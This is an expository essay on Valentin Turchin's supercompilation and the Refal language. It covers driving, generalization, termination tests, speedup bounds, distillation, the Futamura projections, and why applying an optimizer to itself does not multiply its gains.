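# Turchin's supercompilation and what it shows about programs that optimize themselves

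## Turchin, Refal and the idea of programs that study programs

Supercompilation is a method for turning one program into another that gives the same results, ideally in fewer steps. A supercompiler traces the computations the original program could carry out when some or all of its inputs are unknown, and builds the new program from that trace. Programmers can write a supercompiler in the language it transforms, which lets it process its own source code. Writers on self-improving AI cite supercompilation for this reason.

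Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet and later American physicist, cybernetician and computer scientist, began work on supercompilation in Moscow in the early 1970s. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Biographical Notes on Valentin Turchin* list three degrees in theoretical physics, the last from 1963, and research on neutrons and solids before he turned to computing at the Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. There he designed Refal, the programming language of the first supercompilers. According to the foreword by Loren Graham of Columbia University to Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), Turchin defended the physicist Andrei Sakharov against attacks in the press in September 1973, and his institute responded by demoting him and then dismissing him in July 1974, after which other employers would not hire him. He left the Soviet Union in 1977 and joined the City College of New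 York in 1979.

### Refal in one function

Refal stands for "Recursive Functional Algorithmic Language". Konovalov (2021), in *Introduction to the Refal programming language*, gives a small function that replaces every letter A in a string with B (shown here with different variable names):

```
ReplaceAtoB {
  'A' e.Rest = 'B' <ReplaceAtoB e.Rest>;
  s.First e.Rest = s.First <ReplaceAtoB e.Rest>;
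  /* empty */ = /* empty */;
}
```

Each line is a rule, with a pattern to the left of the equals sign and a replacement to the right. The variable `s.First` stands for exactly one symbol, `e.Rest` for any run of symbols, including none. Angle brackets mark a function call that the machine still has to carry out. To do so, the machine tries the rules from the top, takes the first one whose pattern fits the argument, and puts the right side in place of the call. With the string CAT the computation runs like this:

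```
<ReplaceAtoB 'CAT'>
'C' <ReplaceAtoB 'AT'>     (second rule)
'CB' <ReplaceAtoB 'T'>     (first rule)
'CBT' <ReplaceAtoB >       (second rule)
'CBT'                      (third rule)
```

The order of the rules matters. If the first two were swapped, the more general pattern would match every A first, and the function would copy its input unchanged.

Turchin (1993) points out in *Program transformation with metasystem transitions* that matching and substitution are the only operations in the language. This simplicity makes it easier for one program to analyze another. The whole state of a computation is a single expression, such as the third line above. Replacing 'T' in that line with the variable `e.Rest` makes it describe infinitely many states at once. Turchin calls such a description a configuration, and a supercompiler works with configurations.

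### Equivalent programs, interpreters and specializers

Konovalov also gives a shorter version of the same function, here again with different variable names:

```
ReplaceAtoB {
  e.Before 'A' e.After = e.Before 'B' <ReplaceAtoB e.After>;
  e.All = e.All;
}
```

Here the first rule finds the first A in the string and skips everything before it. On a string of 1,000 symbols with a single A, the longer version takes 1,001 steps and the shorter one takes two. The real gain is much less than 500-fold, because the machine still has to scan the string for the A within a single step. But both versions give the same output on every string, and a program transformer depends on being able to change how long a program takes without changing what it computes.

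Two programs are usually called equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Turchin's 1993 paper uses a looser notion, in which the new program must agree with the old one wherever the old one gives an answer, but may also give an answer where the old one does not. For example, a function might return its first argument and ignore its second. If the machine computes the second argument first, and that computation runs forever, the program never gives an answer. A transformed program that drops the unused argument does finish. Most users would welcome this change, though strictly speaking it alters the program's behavior.

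A program can also be data for another program. According to Klimov (2022), in *Why are partial evaluation and supercompilation still not widely used in practice?*, Turchin said in 1971 that people must learn to manipulate programs as they manipulate numbers in Fortran. In Refal, if one function receives the text of another with its call brackets (`<` and `>`) intact, the machine executes the call instead of passing on its text. Turchin's *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986), the main paper on the method, solves this with a "metacode" that replaces every variable and call bracket with an inert counterpart marked by an asterisk, and every real asterisk with the pair `*V`.

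Turchin proves that no code can leave ordinary data unchanged and alter only variables and calls. Suppose there were such a code, and write μE for the coded form of an expression E that contains a variable. Then μE is ordinary data, so coding it again changes nothing, and μ(μE) = μE. E and μE are then two different expressions with the same coded form, which makes decoding impossible. Each extra level of programs about programs therefore makes the text longer. A variable that takes up two symbols after one round of coding takes up three after the next.

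An interpreter is the most familiar program that takes other programs as data. We can write it as L(p, x), where p is a program and x is its input, so that L(P, X) gives the result of running P on X. Interpreters are easy to write but slow to run, because at every step the machine has to work out what the text of P requires before doing it.

Specialization is a way to remove such repeated work. Turchin (1986) considers a function f(x, y) in which y has a fixed value Y. If g(x) always gives the same result as f(x, Y), a mathematician treats the two as the same function. To a programmer, f(x, Y) means running the general algorithm with y set to Y, while g(x) could be any algorithm that gives the same results, possibly a much faster one. A specializer, also called a partial evaluator, is a program that takes f and Y and produces such a g.

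Take the power function, defined by two rules:

- power(x, 0) = 1
- power(x, n) = x · power(x, n − 1) for n greater than 0

To compute power(5, 3) = 125, the machine checks four times whether n has reached 0, subtracts three times and multiplies three times: ten operations, not counting the calls themselves. None of the checks and subtractions depends on x. A specializer that knows n = 3 can do them once, in advance, and output

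cube(x) = x · x · x

which needs two multiplications. (A specializer without a rule that multiplying by 1 changes nothing would leave x · x · x · 1, with three.) The gain depends heavily on which input is known. Fix x = 5 and leave n open, and almost nothing improves, because the length of the computation depends on n, and the checks and subtractions have to stay.

Specializing an interpreter L(P, x) with the program P fixed and x left open produces a program that does what P does without the interpreter, so P has been compiled. This is the first of the three Futamura projections. Klimov (2012), in *Towards application of supercompilation and metacomputation to high performance computing*, shows a small example from a supercompiler for Java. The source program approximates the square root of a by repeating the assignment x = 0.5 · (x + a/x), but it stores this formula as a tree of objects,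 one for each number, variable and operator, and an interpreter walks through the tree in every round. In the supercompiler's output, the tree is gone and the loop contains ordinary arithmetic.

Supercompilation includes specialization, but it can also improve a program when every input is unknown, for example by merging two passes over a string into one. Most program transformers of the time applied equivalence rules to the program text, one after another, as a mathematician rewrites a formula. Turchin instead treated the program as a machine, and he called the supercompiler "a product of cybernetic thinking", cybernetics being the study of control and organization in systems of every kind. The supercompiler *super*vises the running of this machine and *compiles* a new program from the observations, hence the name. It leaves the original program unchanged and discards it at the end.

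### The metasystem transition

This picture was based on a theory of evolution that Turchin laid out in *The Phenomenon of Science*. Klimov (2024), in *V.F. Turchin’s Scientific Legacy and his Cybernetic Foundation of Mathematics*, dates the writing of the book to around 1970. A Soviet publisher accepted the manuscript but dropped it after Turchin fell out of favor, so the book first appeared in English, in New York, in 1977.

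Its central concept is the metasystem transition. Several systems of one kind come together in a larger whole, and with them arises a new mechanism that controls them. The larger whole is a metasystem with respect to its parts. Turchin, in *On the Path Toward the Human Being*, the book's third chapter, adds a second description in terms of activities: whatever activity stood at the top of the old system comes under the control of a new one. He applies this to the history of animals and gets a chain of short formulas:

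- control of position = movement
- control of movement = irritability, or the simple reflex
- control of irritability = the complex reflex
- control of reflexes = associating, or learning from experience
- control of associating = thinking

At each step, something that used to be fixed becomes variable. An animal with only inborn reflexes responds to the same situation in the same way all its life. Once reflexes come under control, experience can change them, and a dog begins to salivate at a whistle that has always come with food. But the dog can connect only things it has encountered together. In *The Phenomenon of Science*, Turchin treats thinking as the freedom to connect things that never occurred together. His example is someone who needs to drive a nail but has no hammer, and picks up a bronze bust of Napoleon. *The Metasystem Transition*, a later article by Turchin and Cliff Joslyn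 on the Principia Cybernetica Web, adds one more formula to the chain: control of human thinking = culture.

Turchin calls his account of thinking a hypothesis, and Graham asks in his foreword whether readers can get a clear understanding of the term "metasystem transition". Its definition also changed. In the 1977 book, a transition involves many copies of a system, and replication and selection produce the new structure. The later article allows a transition with a single system under control. Computing needs this looser definition, since a supercompiler may control just one program, but the biological explanation depended on replication and selection. The evolutionary account seems to be why Turchin looked for programs that control programs, but it is not evidence that a stack of such programs becomes more capable as it grows.

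The "stairway effect" is the part of the theory that shaped Refal most directly. In *From Step to Step*, Turchin describes a baby at the foot of a giant stone stairway. For years the child cannot climb even one step, but once it can, it can climb the whole stairway, because every step is like the first. His main historical example is toolmaking. People who have learned to make a tool for working on some material can make a second tool to improve the first, a third to improve the second, and so on.

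Computers had already been through a few such steps. Turchin and Joslyn count the stored program, which controls the machine's arithmetic, and then the Fortran translator, which produces the stored program from human-written text. But people built each one by hand. Turchin wanted a language in which the machine could make such steps itself, as often as needed, and he described this in his 1986 paper as the philosophy behind Refal. He thought machine intelligence would require this ability.

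To fulfill this wish, the supercompiler must be written in the same language as the programs it transforms. A transformer for language A that is written in language B cannot transform itself, so anyone who wants to improve it needs another transformer, for B, perhaps written in a third language. Each new level then requires more human work. With a single language, one transformer works at every level, and the metacode allows any program to be passed as data to the program above it.

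The language must also be able to express the transformer's results. For this, Turchin used a restricted form, strict Refal, in which a pattern can match an argument in at most one way. (The short version of ReplaceAtoB is not strict, because its first pattern can match a string with several A's in several ways.) According to Konovalov, if a program is in strict Refal, the results of driving it (running it step by step on unknown inputs) can always be written in strict Refal too. The same is not true of Refal-5, a later and richer version of the language.

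Unlimited repetition was still only a plan two decades later. In the 1993 paper, Turchin describes towers in which a supercompiler works on an interpreter, which works on another interpreter, and so on down to an ordinary function. He expected that adding levels might bring further gains, but found this hard to check by hand, and his supercompiler was not yet connected to even one such interpreter.

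### From the Moscow seminars to SCP4

Konovalov and Klimov give these dates for the main steps:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1968 | First publication on Refal, under the title "Metaalgorithmic language" |
| 1972 | Turchin's first paper on equivalent transformation of Refal functions |
| 1974–75 | Seminars on supercompilation for a group of students in Moscow |
| 1980 | Report on Refal, compilation and metasystem analysis, New York University |
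| 1981 | SCP1, the first supercompiler, by Turchin, R. Nirenberg and D. V. Turchin |
| 1984 | SCP2 |
| 1986 | *The Concept of a Supercompiler* |
| 1993 | SCP3, by Turchin and Andrei Nemytykh |
| 1999 | SCP4, by Nemytykh under Turchin's supervision |

According to Klimov, the Moscow seminars already covered the core ideas of supercompilation: driving, the analysis of configurations and the problem of making the process stop. The 1980 report set out the whole project, and Klimov thinks many of its ideas remain underdeveloped.

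In 1982 Turchin, Nirenberg and D. V. Turchin published their experiments with the first working model. In one, they gave the supercompiler a test that is true of a binary number x if 11011110 + x = 100010100. Its definition used only general procedures for addition and for checking equality, with no subtraction. The supercompiler turned the test into a program that returns "true" only for x = 110110. In decimal, the equation is 222 + x = 276 and the answer is 54. The equation is trivial, but the supercompiler solved it by following the addition procedure with x unknown.

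The 1986 paper brought the method to a wider audience, with examples from a supercompiler that ran on an IBM/370 mainframe. In the 1990s Turchin also turned to Java. Ben Goertzel's *Profile of Valentin Turchin* describes the company Turchin founded for this purpose, with Russian scientists aged 30 to 75, half of them around New York and half in Moscow. Work on Refal continued, and *Finite Countermodel Based Verification for Program Transformation (A Case Study)* (2015) still ranked SCP4 as the most advanced supercompiler for the language. None of these systems became an everyday tool for programmers. In 2022 Klimov, who had helped build the Java supercompiler, placed supercompilation as a whole at the research and prototype stage.

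## How a supercompiler works and how much it can gain

In his 1993 paper, Turchin demonstrates the method on a small program that goes through a string of a's twice. The function Fa turns every a into b, Fb turns every b into c, and F applies one after the other. In ordinary function notation, with [] for the empty string:

```
F(x) = Fb(Fa(x))

Fa('a' x) = 'b' Fa(x)
Fa([])    = []

Fb('b' x) = 'c' Fb(x)
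Fb([])    = []
```

With the string aa, the machine takes one step to replace F by Fb(Fa(aa)), three steps to turn aa into bb, and three more to turn bb into cc. A string of n letters takes 1 + (n + 1) + (n + 1) = 2n + 3 steps. Along the way, the machine builds a string of n b's and then takes it apart.

### Driving and looping back

The supercompiler runs this program without knowing x. This is driving, and it starts from the configuration F(x).

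```
[1]  F(x)
[2]  Fb(Fa(x))
       if x is empty:         result []
       if x starts with 'a':  go to [3], with x now the rest
[3]  Fb('b' Fa(x))
     'c' Fb(Fa(x))            same call as [2]
```

The step from [1] to [2] is the same for every x. In [2], Fb cannot take a step, because its rules require an argument that is empty or starts with b, and the argument is still an unfinished call. So the supercompiler works on Fa instead. Fa's next step depends on x, so the trace branches. If x is empty, both functions return the empty string. If x starts with a, Fa outputs a b, which Fb can immediately use to output a c.

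That c is finished output. The remaining computation, Fb(Fa(x)), is configuration [2] again, except that x now stands for a string one letter shorter. The supercompiler links the end of the trace back to [2], which completes the graph.

To write the residual program, the supercompiler makes a function out of each configuration that a later one links back to. The unknowns become the function's parameters and the branches become its rules. Here there is only one such configuration, and Turchin keeps the name F for it:

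```
F('a' x) = 'c' F(x)
F([])    = []
```

The new program takes n + 1 steps, and no b ever appears. The two passes merge because the supercompiler works from the outside in, taking a step in Fb as soon as there is a letter for it. The Refal machine works from the inside out and finishes Fa before it starts Fb. Driving in that order would have closed a loop around Fa alone.

### Generalization

Programmers often write such a task with an accumulator, an extra variable (here acc) that collects the result while the function works through its input:

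```
F(x) = Fb([], Fa([], x))

Fa(acc, 'a' rest) = Fa(acc 'b', rest)
Fa(acc, [])       = acc

Fb(acc, 'b' rest) = Fb(acc 'c', rest)
Fb(acc, [])       = acc
```

This version also takes 2n + 3 steps. But as long as x keeps starting with a, driving it produces a series without end:

```
Fb([], Fa([], x))
Fb([], Fa('b', x))
Fb([], Fa('bb', x))
...
```

No configuration repeats an earlier one, because the accumulator keeps growing. Fb never gets a letter to process either, since Fa returns nothing until it reaches the end of the string.

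The supercompiler therefore generalizes. It compares the first two configurations, keeps what they share and puts a variable where they differ, which gives Fb([], Fa(y, x)). This covers the whole series, and one more step of driving leads back to it. But y can now be any string, so the graph no longer shows that y consists of b's, one for each a in the input so far. When x runs out, Fb([], y) remains with y unknown, and the supercompiler has to build a second loop for Fb. The residual program has two loops, one after the other, and is the same algorithm as the original.

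Turchin could merge these loops only by placing an interpreter between the supercompiler and the program. Direct supercompilation makes one program about twice as fast but does not speed up another that computes the same function and originally took the same number of steps.

### When to stop driving

A human reader can see that the series above will never end, but a supercompiler needs a test to detect this. No test can identify exactly the infinite computations, because the problem is undecidable. According to *Turchin's Relation for Call-by-Name Computations* (Nepeivoda, 2016), a supercompiler must therefore risk either driving forever or cutting off computations that would have ended on their own. Most supercompilers take the second risk.

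Turchin's own test, from 1986, uses only the call stack, the list of unfinished function calls, innermost first. It stops driving when an earlier stack consists of two parts, Top and Context, a later one consists of Top, Middle and Context, and the computation has not touched Context in between. In the accumulator example, the first two configurations both have the stack Fa, Fb, and the computation has not touched Fb. Top is Fa, Context is Fb and Middle is empty, so the test stops driving right away. In Nepeivoda's example, a program that computes logarithms, the stack g, f later becomes g, h, f, so Middle is h.

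The other common test, homeomorphic embedding, compares whole configurations, including their arguments. An earlier configuration is embedded in a later one if deleting parts of the later one can produce the earlier one. For example, Fb([], Fa([], x)) is embedded in Fb([], Fa('b', x)) because deleting the b from the second produces the first. But a(c(b)) is not embedded in c(a(b)), because deletion cannot change the order. Kruskal's tree theorem guarantees that any infinite sequence of expressions built from finitely many symbols contains an earlier one embedded in a later one. Glück and Sørensen use this theorem in *A Roadmap to Metacomputation by Supercompilation* to show that their supercompiler always finishes.

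The choice of test affects the residual program. For the logarithm program, Nepeivoda gets seven rules with Turchin's test and ten with embedding, and the shorter program is also more efficient.

Turchin claimed in 1986 that such choices can never make the result wrong. He divides the supercompiler into a core and a strategy. The core carries out the driving and checks, for example, that a generalization is correct. It is small and does not change, so programmers need to debug it only once. The strategy decides where to stop and what to generalize. It grows as methods improve, and may take advice from the user. Turchin argues that if the core is correct, the new program will be equivalent to the original (in his looser sense of equivalence) whatever errors the strategy contains. This is because every link in the graph is either a real step of the original program or a move to a configuration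 that includes the current one. A strategy that generalizes too early still gives a slow program, and one that generalizes too late may keep the supercompiler from ever finishing.

This seems right, but it means a lot depends on the core being correct. Looping back needs particular care. A supercompiler that linked F(x) to itself before taking any step would output F(x) = F(x), which runs forever. Glück and Sørensen call the correctness proof easy for the single steps but "more involved" when looping back is included. Real cores have also had bugs. Chen and Parreaux (2024), in *The Long Way to Deforestation (Technical Report)*, tried a Haskell supercompiler by Maximilian Bolingbroke and Simon Peyton Jones and quickly found a valid program that it turned into one with undefined variables.

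### The linear bound

For the a-to-b-to-c program, supercompilation cuts the number of steps roughly in half, however long the string is. Morten Heine Sørensen proved in 1994 that positive supercompilation can achieve at most a constant-factor gain like this one. Sørensen, Glück and Jones explain in *A positive supercompiler* (1996) that this simplified version is called positive because it passes on the information that a variable matches a pattern, but not the information that it fails to match one. Turchin's supercompiler uses both kinds of information.

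Write T(x) for the number of steps the original program takes on input x, and T′(x) for the residual program. Sørensen's result is that for every program there is a number c such that

T(x) ≤ c · T′(x) for all inputs x.

*The Next 700 Program Transformers* (Hamilton, 2021) gives the idea of the proof. The supercompiler can remove only a constant number of steps between successive calls of a function. In the example, each round of the new loop replaces one step of Fa and one of Fb. Each round takes less work, but the number of rounds grows with the input as before.

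The constant depends on the program and can be large. Sørensen, Glück and Jones specialize a simple string search to a fixed pattern such as AAB. If the text begins with AAA, the simple search matches two A's, fails on the third letter, moves forward one position and repeats comparisons whose outcome is already certain. The residual program skips them, much like the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm. The number of comparisons per letter of text can grow with the length of the pattern in the simple search, but not in the residual program. The gain is a constant factor for any one pattern, but longer patterns allow larger factors.

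Reversing a list shows what the bound rules out. The naive program reverses everything after the first item and then appends that item at the end:

```
reverse([])     = []
reverse(x : xs) = append(reverse(xs), [x])

append([], ys)     = ys
append(x : xs, ys) = x : append(xs, ys)
```

Naive list reversal calls append once per item, and each call goes through its entire first argument, so reversing n items takes (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 steps, or 501,501 for 1,000 items. A program that moves the items one by one to the front of an accumulator takes 1,002. The ratio is about 500 for 1,000 items and about 5,000 for 10,000, and it grows without bound as the list gets longer. Positive supercompilation cannot produce the faster program and returns essentially the naive one.

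A person can turn one program into the other by using the associativity of append. Jones (2012), in *Superlinear speedup (Work in Progress)*, observed that the published transformations with superlinear speedups all seemed to need such a "Eureka step", and that these steps had proven very hard to automate.

### Exceptions to the bound

In *Can a supercompiler produce a superlinear improvement?*, Romanenko (2008) started an online discussion of how far the bound extends. His example is a program with an unused argument, which almost any supercompiler will drop. In a strict language such as Refal, which computes all arguments first, this saves the work of computing that argument, which can be any amount. A lazy language computes an argument only when it needs the value, so dropping an unused one saves nothing.

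Hamilton then asked whether the bound holds at least for lazy languages. Sergei Abramov replied that it does for Turchin's classical method, but not for SCP4 with the analyses Nemytykh had added. In his example, a function builds a binary tree that doubles in size with each item in a list, so 30 items give more than a billion leaves. A second function walks through the whole tree and always returns "true", and the program then returns the original list. SCP4 detects that "true" is the only possible result of the check and removes both functions. The gain is exponential in both lazy and strict languages. Klimov, who had just written that users of a lazy language would notice hardly any difference in speed, withdrew the statement.

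Romanenko objected that SCP4 is supercompilation plus another technique, which anyone could also add to a rival method. I think the bound should therefore be read as limiting only what driving, generalization and looping back achieve on their own, not what a larger system built around them can do.

Hamilton's 2021 paper adds an exception that arises during generalization, when the supercompiler detects that two parts of a configuration are identical and computes them only once. In his example, this turns an exponential-time program into a linear-time one, though the program only returns 0. He found very few useful programs that benefit.

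### Distillation

Distillation, a method Hamilton introduced in 2007, does find the fast list reversal. An ordinary supercompiler compares configurations to decide whether to loop back or generalize, whereas a distiller first supercompiles each configuration and then compares the resulting graphs.

Driving the naive reversal produces one append inside another:

```
append(reverse(xs), [x])
append(append(reverse(xs), [y]), [x])
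```

A supercompiler has to break up this growing expression. The distiller first turns the two nested appends into a single pass that adds both y and x at the end. The graphs for one append and for two then have the same shape and differ only in what follows the end of the list. Generalization puts a variable there, which is the accumulator of the fast program.

The construction can be repeated. Hamilton defines a hierarchy in which supercompilation is level 1, distillation is level 2, and each further level compares graphs from the level below. He proves that every level terminates and that, without sharing identical parts, level k can speed up a program by at most a factor of order n^(k−1) for inputs of size n. This factor is constant for level 1 and proportional to n for level 2. In practice, he found little to gain beyond level 2, because programmers rarely write programs that inefficient.

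Chen and Parreaux doubt that a compiler should attempt such improvements. If a program is fast enough only because the optimizer found a better algorithm, a small edit may stop the optimizer from finding it and make the program unusably slow. Database users already have this problem with queries.

### The practical record

Klimov reports that getting good results from the Java supercompiler required a lot of manual control through various options. The residual code was surprisingly readable, but it was hard to trace how the supercompiler had produced it.

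The most detailed measurements come from Haskell. For *Call-by-need supercompilation* (2013), Bolingbroke built a supercompiler into the Glasgow Haskell Compiler, the language's main compiler, and tested it on 30 small programs. The table gives the averages (geometric means) and some individual results, all relative to the compiler's normal optimizations.

| Program | Run time | Memory allocated | Code size | Compile time |
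|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −42% | −34% | +37% | ×20 |
| TreeFlip | −91% | −100% | +33% | ×8 |
| integrate | −62% | −61% | +98% | ×481 |
| SumSquare | −12% | +109% | +32% | ×4 |
| queens | 0% | +41% | +89% | ×357 |
| tak | 0% | +8,227% | +48% | ×292 |

The average run time makes the method look more effective than it is, because many of the test programs, such as TreeFlip, offer obvious opportunities for merging passes. Twelve others come from a standard collection that was not written with supercompilation in mind. Of these, six showed no change in run time, one became slower, and only two improved by more than 4%. Compiling the twelve took about 60 to 1,300 times as long.

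In SumSquare, the termination test stopped the driving too early for two loops to merge. With tak, the supercompiler split one loop into several functions, which a later stage of the compiler could no longer optimize well. Supercompilation of tak and two other programs had not finished after several hours, so Bolingbroke adjusted the settings by hand. In his view, a main unsolved problem is how to make a supercompiler aggressive enough to be useful without massively increasing the amount of code. Peyton Jones, his supervisor, later told Chen and Parreaux that they had never achieved results where the speedup outweighed the extreme duplication of code, a harsher judgment than the average growth of 37% would suggest.

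Chen and Parreaux also tested three publicly available research tools on 66 programs averaging just 16 lines. The supercompiler failed to finish within a reasonable time on three of the programs, and the distiller on seven. Chen and Parreaux had an interest in the comparison because they have a competing tool, Lumberhack. It only removes intermediate data, like the string of b's above, and is less powerful than a supercompiler. But it processed 38 larger programs, 5,000 lines in total, in less than two minutes.

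Klimov says there is no push-button optimizer because the task turned out to be harder than the founders had imagined. Programmers expect an optimizing compiler to work without supervision, in time roughly proportional to the length of the program, but supercompilation takes much longer. He considers it a more fundamental obstacle that no "most optimized program" exists for the algorithms to approach, and that the machine has no information about what the user wants, which nobody knows how to specify. In the SumSquare example, whether a program that runs 12% faster but allocates twice as much memory is an improvement depends on who is using it. Klimov therefore recommends interactive tools in which a person makes the decisions and the computer guarantees correctness. He also wants developers to stop avoiding algorithms that need a supercomputer.

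Programmers can still try the method today with *Mazeppa*, a supercompiler available as an OCaml package. Its documentation works through the power function and the string search, and explains how to restrict supercompilation. Other research on aggressive optimization faces a similar trade-off. In *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization*, Ebrahimzadeh and Shaikhha (2026) contrast conventional optimizers, which take milliseconds but miss opportunities, with superoptimizers, which search for faster code and can take hours on a small fragment. As a compromise, they use a logic solver only to prove that certain safety checks can never fail, so that an ordinary compiler can delete them. This made a matrix multiplication in the language Julia 3.78 times as fast.

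## What happens when the method is applied to itself

A supercompiler is a program, so a programmer can run it on its own source code. The best-known results of doing this are the three Futamura projections, which turn interpreters into compilers. They hold for any specializer written in the language it processes. Supercompilation includes specialization, so they hold for supercompilers too.

### The three Futamura projections

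Let mix be a specializer. It takes a program p with two inputs, together with the first input a, and outputs a residual program r that needs only the second input b:

if r = mix(p, a), then r(b) = p(a, b).

The projections follow from this definition when particular programs take the places of p and a:

```
target   = mix(interpreter, source)
compiler = mix(mix, interpreter)
cogen    = mix(mix, mix)
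```

The first line is the projection from the first section, which compiles a program by specializing an interpreter to it: target(input) = interpreter(source, input).

In the second line, p is mix itself and a is the interpreter. The output is a compiler, because it turns source programs into compiled ones: compiler(source) = mix(interpreter, source) = target.

In the third line, both p and a are mix. Then cogen(interpreter) = mix(mix, interpreter) = compiler. So cogen is a compiler generator, a program that turns an interpreter for any language into a compiler for that language.

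The same equations work for programs other than interpreters. If the power function takes its exponent first, mix(power, 3) is a program that cubes its input. The program mix(mix, power) takes any exponent n and outputs a program that computes nth powers.

A fourth step, which applies the compiler generator to the specializer it was made from, only reproduces the compiler generator: cogen(mix) = mix(mix, mix) = cogen. It produces a new one only when the input is a different specializer. In *An experiment with the fourth Futamura projection*, Glück used an existing specializer called Unmix to turn two other specializers, both for a small flowchart language, into two new compiler generators.

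*The Genesis of Mix* (Sestoft and Søndergaard, 2024) reports that Yoshihiko Futamura published the first two projections in 1971 and added the third in an internal report in 1973. A Swedish group described all three in 1976, as did a Russian report edited by Turchin in 1977. In 1986 Turchin credited Futamura with discovering that specialization turns interpreters into compilers, and wrote that he had rediscovered this independently several years later. Some accounts reverse the order, such as *Programs as Diagrams* (Pavlovic, 2022), which says Futamura arrived at the idea "much later" than Turchin.

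The equations guarantee that the resulting programs are correct, but not that they are fast. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) describes a specializer that only replaces the instruction that reads the first input with one that sets it to the known value. This satisfies the definition of a specializer, so all three projections hold. But the "compiled" program is just the interpreter with the source text attached, and it runs no faster than interpreting the source directly.

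### The first specializers to run on themselves

At the start of 1984, nobody had yet obtained a useful compiler this way. The Swedish group had written its cogen by hand. Neil Jones and Harald Søndergaard began work on a specializer called Mix at the University of Copenhagen in December 1983. Jones hoped to have it running on itself by mid-January, but it took until October. Peter Sestoft, an undergraduate, joined them in the meantime, probably by April.

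The main difficulty was deciding which function calls Mix should carry out in advance and which it should leave in the residual program. If it carries out too few, the residual program is hardly better than the original, and if it carries out too many, the residual program can become huge or even infinite. The early versions made each decision while running, and every decision rule failed. During one experiment that Sestoft left running over lunch, the residual program filled the department server's disk, about 20 MB.

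The solution was to mark up programs beforehand, so that Mix only had to follow the marks. Sestoft and Søndergaard explain why this matters so much for self-application. An interpreter has two inputs, a source program and that program's data, and neither is available yet when Mix specializes itself to the interpreter. Without marks, the output has to work whichever input comes first, which would make it very complex and hard to recognize as a compiler. The marks specify in advance that the source program comes first.

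*An experiment in partial evaluation* (Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard, 1985) reported that Mix had completed all three projections. Its language was a small subset of Lisp with nine kinds of expression, and the researchers still had to mark by hand which function calls to carry out, a step they automated in 1985–86. The compilers were for what *Extended abstract of MIX* (Jones, Sestoft and Søndergaard, 1988) calls toy languages.

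The later projections remain far less useful in practice than the first. *Revisiting the Futamura Projections* (Williams and Perugini, 2018) lists specializers for C, Scheme and Prolog that can perform all three projections, but considers them impractical for this purpose, partly because of performance. Oracle's Graal compiler uses a form of the first projection to compile parts of programs while they run. Its specializer is written in Java and processes Java, so in theory it could also perform the other two. But its developers designed it for a particular kind of interpreter, and it does not work efficiently on itself.

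Self-application is harder for a supercompiler than for Mix. Mix could be applied to itself once its developers had moved the difficult decisions to an earlier stage, but a supercompiler decides where to loop back and what to generalize by comparing configurations as they arise. Andrei Nemytykh, V. A. Pinchuk and Turchin presented the first self-applicable supercompiler in 1996, eleven years after Mix.

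They made the task easier by restricting the language to "flat Refal", in which the right side of a rule contains at most one function call. Flat Refal can still express any computation, but programs often become longer. The supercompiler also performs "metasystem jumps". When one supercompiler processes another, it normally has to simulate the other step by step, but a jump lets it have the machine directly execute any stretch of the other's work that involves no unknown values. In their summary, they mention tests but don't say whether any produced a compiler or a compiler generator.

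### Why the gains do not multiply

Pavlovic writes that if each projection brings a tenfold speedup, applying all three "gives a speedup by a factor 1000". The tenfold figure is an assumption for the sake of illustration, not a measurement. But even if we accept it, the conclusion does not follow, because the three projections speed up three different tasks. Suppose each task takes 100 seconds at first:

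| Task | Without the projection | With the projection |
|---|---|---|
| Run program P once | interpreter(P, x): 100 s | target(x): 10 s |
| Compile P | mix(interpreter, P): 100 s | compiler(P): 10 s |
| Make a compiler | mix(mix, interpreter): 100 s | cogen(interpreter): 10 s |

The compiler outputs the same target program as mix does, only sooner, so P takes 10 seconds to run in either case. Making the compiler, compiling P and running it once takes 30 seconds, compared with 100 for the interpreter alone. For 1,000 runs, the figures are 10,020 and 100,000 seconds. The speedup grows with the number of runs, towards a limit of a factor of 10.

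Speedups multiply when several layers slow down the same computation. If a program P runs under three nested interpreters, and each makes the computation ten times slower, then removing all three makes it 1,000 times faster. Jones describes an experiment in which computing n! required an interpreter to interpret itself at n levels, so the time grew exponentially with n. Removing these layers requires applying the first projection repeatedly, and the second and third projections do not make P run faster.

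### An optimizer that optimizes itself

None of the projections produces a better specializer. For that, one would have to use the method on its own code as an ordinary optimizer. Let s be the source code of an optimizer that takes a program and outputs an equivalent one, and write s(p) for its output on program p. Running it on itself gives a new optimizer:

s1 = s(s)

If the optimizer works correctly, s1 computes the same function as s, perhaps faster. For every program p, then, s1(p) = s(p), and in particular

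s1(s) = s(s) = s1.

Suppose s needs an hour to optimize its own source code, and s1 is twice as fast. Then s1 does the same job in half an hour, but the result is s1 again. The new optimizer saves time on every program, but it finds no improvement that the old one would have missed. (This would not hold for an optimizer that stops at a time limit, since its output depends on its speed.)

The other option is to feed in the new code instead of the old. This gives s1(s1) = s(s1), which is s optimized twice. It helps only if a second pass improves on the first, that is, if the method is not idempotent. Turchin wrote in 1993 that most optimization methods, including direct supercompilation, are essentially idempotent. He did not prove this, but the one-pass program F from the previous section is an easy example. Driving F(x) leads either to the empty string or to 'c' F(x), which loops back to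 the start, so the supercompiler outputs the same two rules again.

Even if a second or third pass made the optimizer faster, each new version would still compute the same function as s. Turchin's looser notion of equivalence allows a small exception, because a transformed program may give answers where the original gave none. The new optimizer might therefore finish on some programs that would make s run forever. But s did finish on its own source code, so s1(s) = s1 still holds.

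### An interpreter in between

Turchin's 1993 paper offers a way around idempotence. Instead of supercompiling a program directly, he supercompiles an interpreter that is running the program. His main example is the two-loop program with an accumulator, which direct supercompilation leaves essentially unchanged. Its computation has four kinds of step:

- A: remove an a from the input and add a b to the intermediate string
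- M: the input is empty, so move on to the second loop
- B: remove a b from the intermediate string and add a c to the output
- E: the intermediate string is empty, so return the output

On the input aa, the computation history is AAMBBE. Every history has some number of A's, then M, then some number of B's, then E. This pattern also matches impossible histories such as AAMBE, in which one b is left over when the intermediate string should be empty.

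Turchin's interpreter takes the whole pattern and an input, and selects the history that fits. An ordinary interpreter follows the steps in the order they happen, but his can also start from the end of a history or examine two loops at once. The supercompiler then drives this interpreter with the input unknown, so it compares and generalizes histories of the program as well as the arguments of its functions.

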